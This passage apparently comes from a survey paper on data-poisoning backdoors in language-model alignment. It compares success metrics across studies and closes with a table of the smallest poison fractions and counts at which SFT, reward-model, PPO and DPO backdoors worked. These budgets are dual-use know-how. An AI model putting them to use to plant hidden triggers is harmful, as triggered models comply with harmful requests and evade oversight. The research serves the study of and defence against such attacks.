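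Attack success rates ignore severity. Sanderson and colleagues count a one-line agreement to help and a detailed harmful answer as equal successes. They found that adding SFT poison made triggered responses more harmful even where the success rate hardly changed. Papers also differ in whether they correct for a baseline. *POISONBENCH* subtracts how often a clean model mentions the name, whereas Dutta and colleagues report raw success rates.

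The choice of measure does not fully explain why the studies' results differ. With 1% of the pairs poisoned, Sanderson and colleagues found a gap of 6.4 points between the clean reward model's scores for ordinary and triggered responses from Llama-3 8B. Pathmanathan and colleagues found gaps of 0.4 to 1.8 points in their models with 1% random poisoning. Sanderson and colleagues' SFT data contained poison with a different trigger, and the two reward models may use different scales, but a difference this large probably also reflects the base models and training settings. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. They found that a lower β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, made the backdoor stronger.

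### Budgets by stage

The table gives the smallest dose at which each attack worked, or the largest at which it failed. Only the fine-tuning result in the first row comes from an experiment that varied N.

| Stage and setting | Study | Poison fraction | Poison count k | Dataset size N | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, language switch | Souly and colleagues | 0.05% to 9% | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 | over 80% success |
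| SFT, compliance with harmful requests | Sanderson and colleagues | 0.37% | 90 | 24,500 | over 90% success, removed by clean PPO or DPO |
| Reward model, partial reversal | Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% | 212 | 42,500 | triggered accuracy 42.5% |
| Reward model, near-complete reversal | Rando and Tramèr | 4% to 5% | 1,700 to 2,130 | 42,500 | triggered accuracy 28% to 30% |
| PPO policy, SFT also poisoned | Rando and Tramèr | 5% | 2,130 | 42,500 | lower scores on triggered prompts |
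| PPO policy, two epochs or one topic | Rando and Tramèr | 3% | 1,280 | 42,500 | worked, but weaker or narrower |
| PPO policy, violent prompts only | Dutta and colleagues | 1% | 425 | 42,500 | over 60% success |
| PPO policy, clean SFT | Sanderson and colleagues | 5% | 2,130* | 42,500* | near-zero success |
| DPO policy, random pairs, clean SFT | Sanderson and colleagues | 1.5% to 2% | 640 to 850* | 42,500* | 92.8% to 100% success |
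| DPO policy, random pairs | Pathmanathan and colleagues | 4% to 5% | 1,700 to 2,130 | 42,537 | score gap of 3.0 to 6.3 |
| DPO policy, pairs selected with model access | Pathmanathan and colleagues | 0.5% to 1% | 212 to 425 | 42,537 | score gap of 1.6 to 5.0 |
| DPO policy, topic trigger | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 10% | not stated | not stated | 7% to 30% success |

*An asterisk marks a figure that assumes the study used the whole of harmless-base.*
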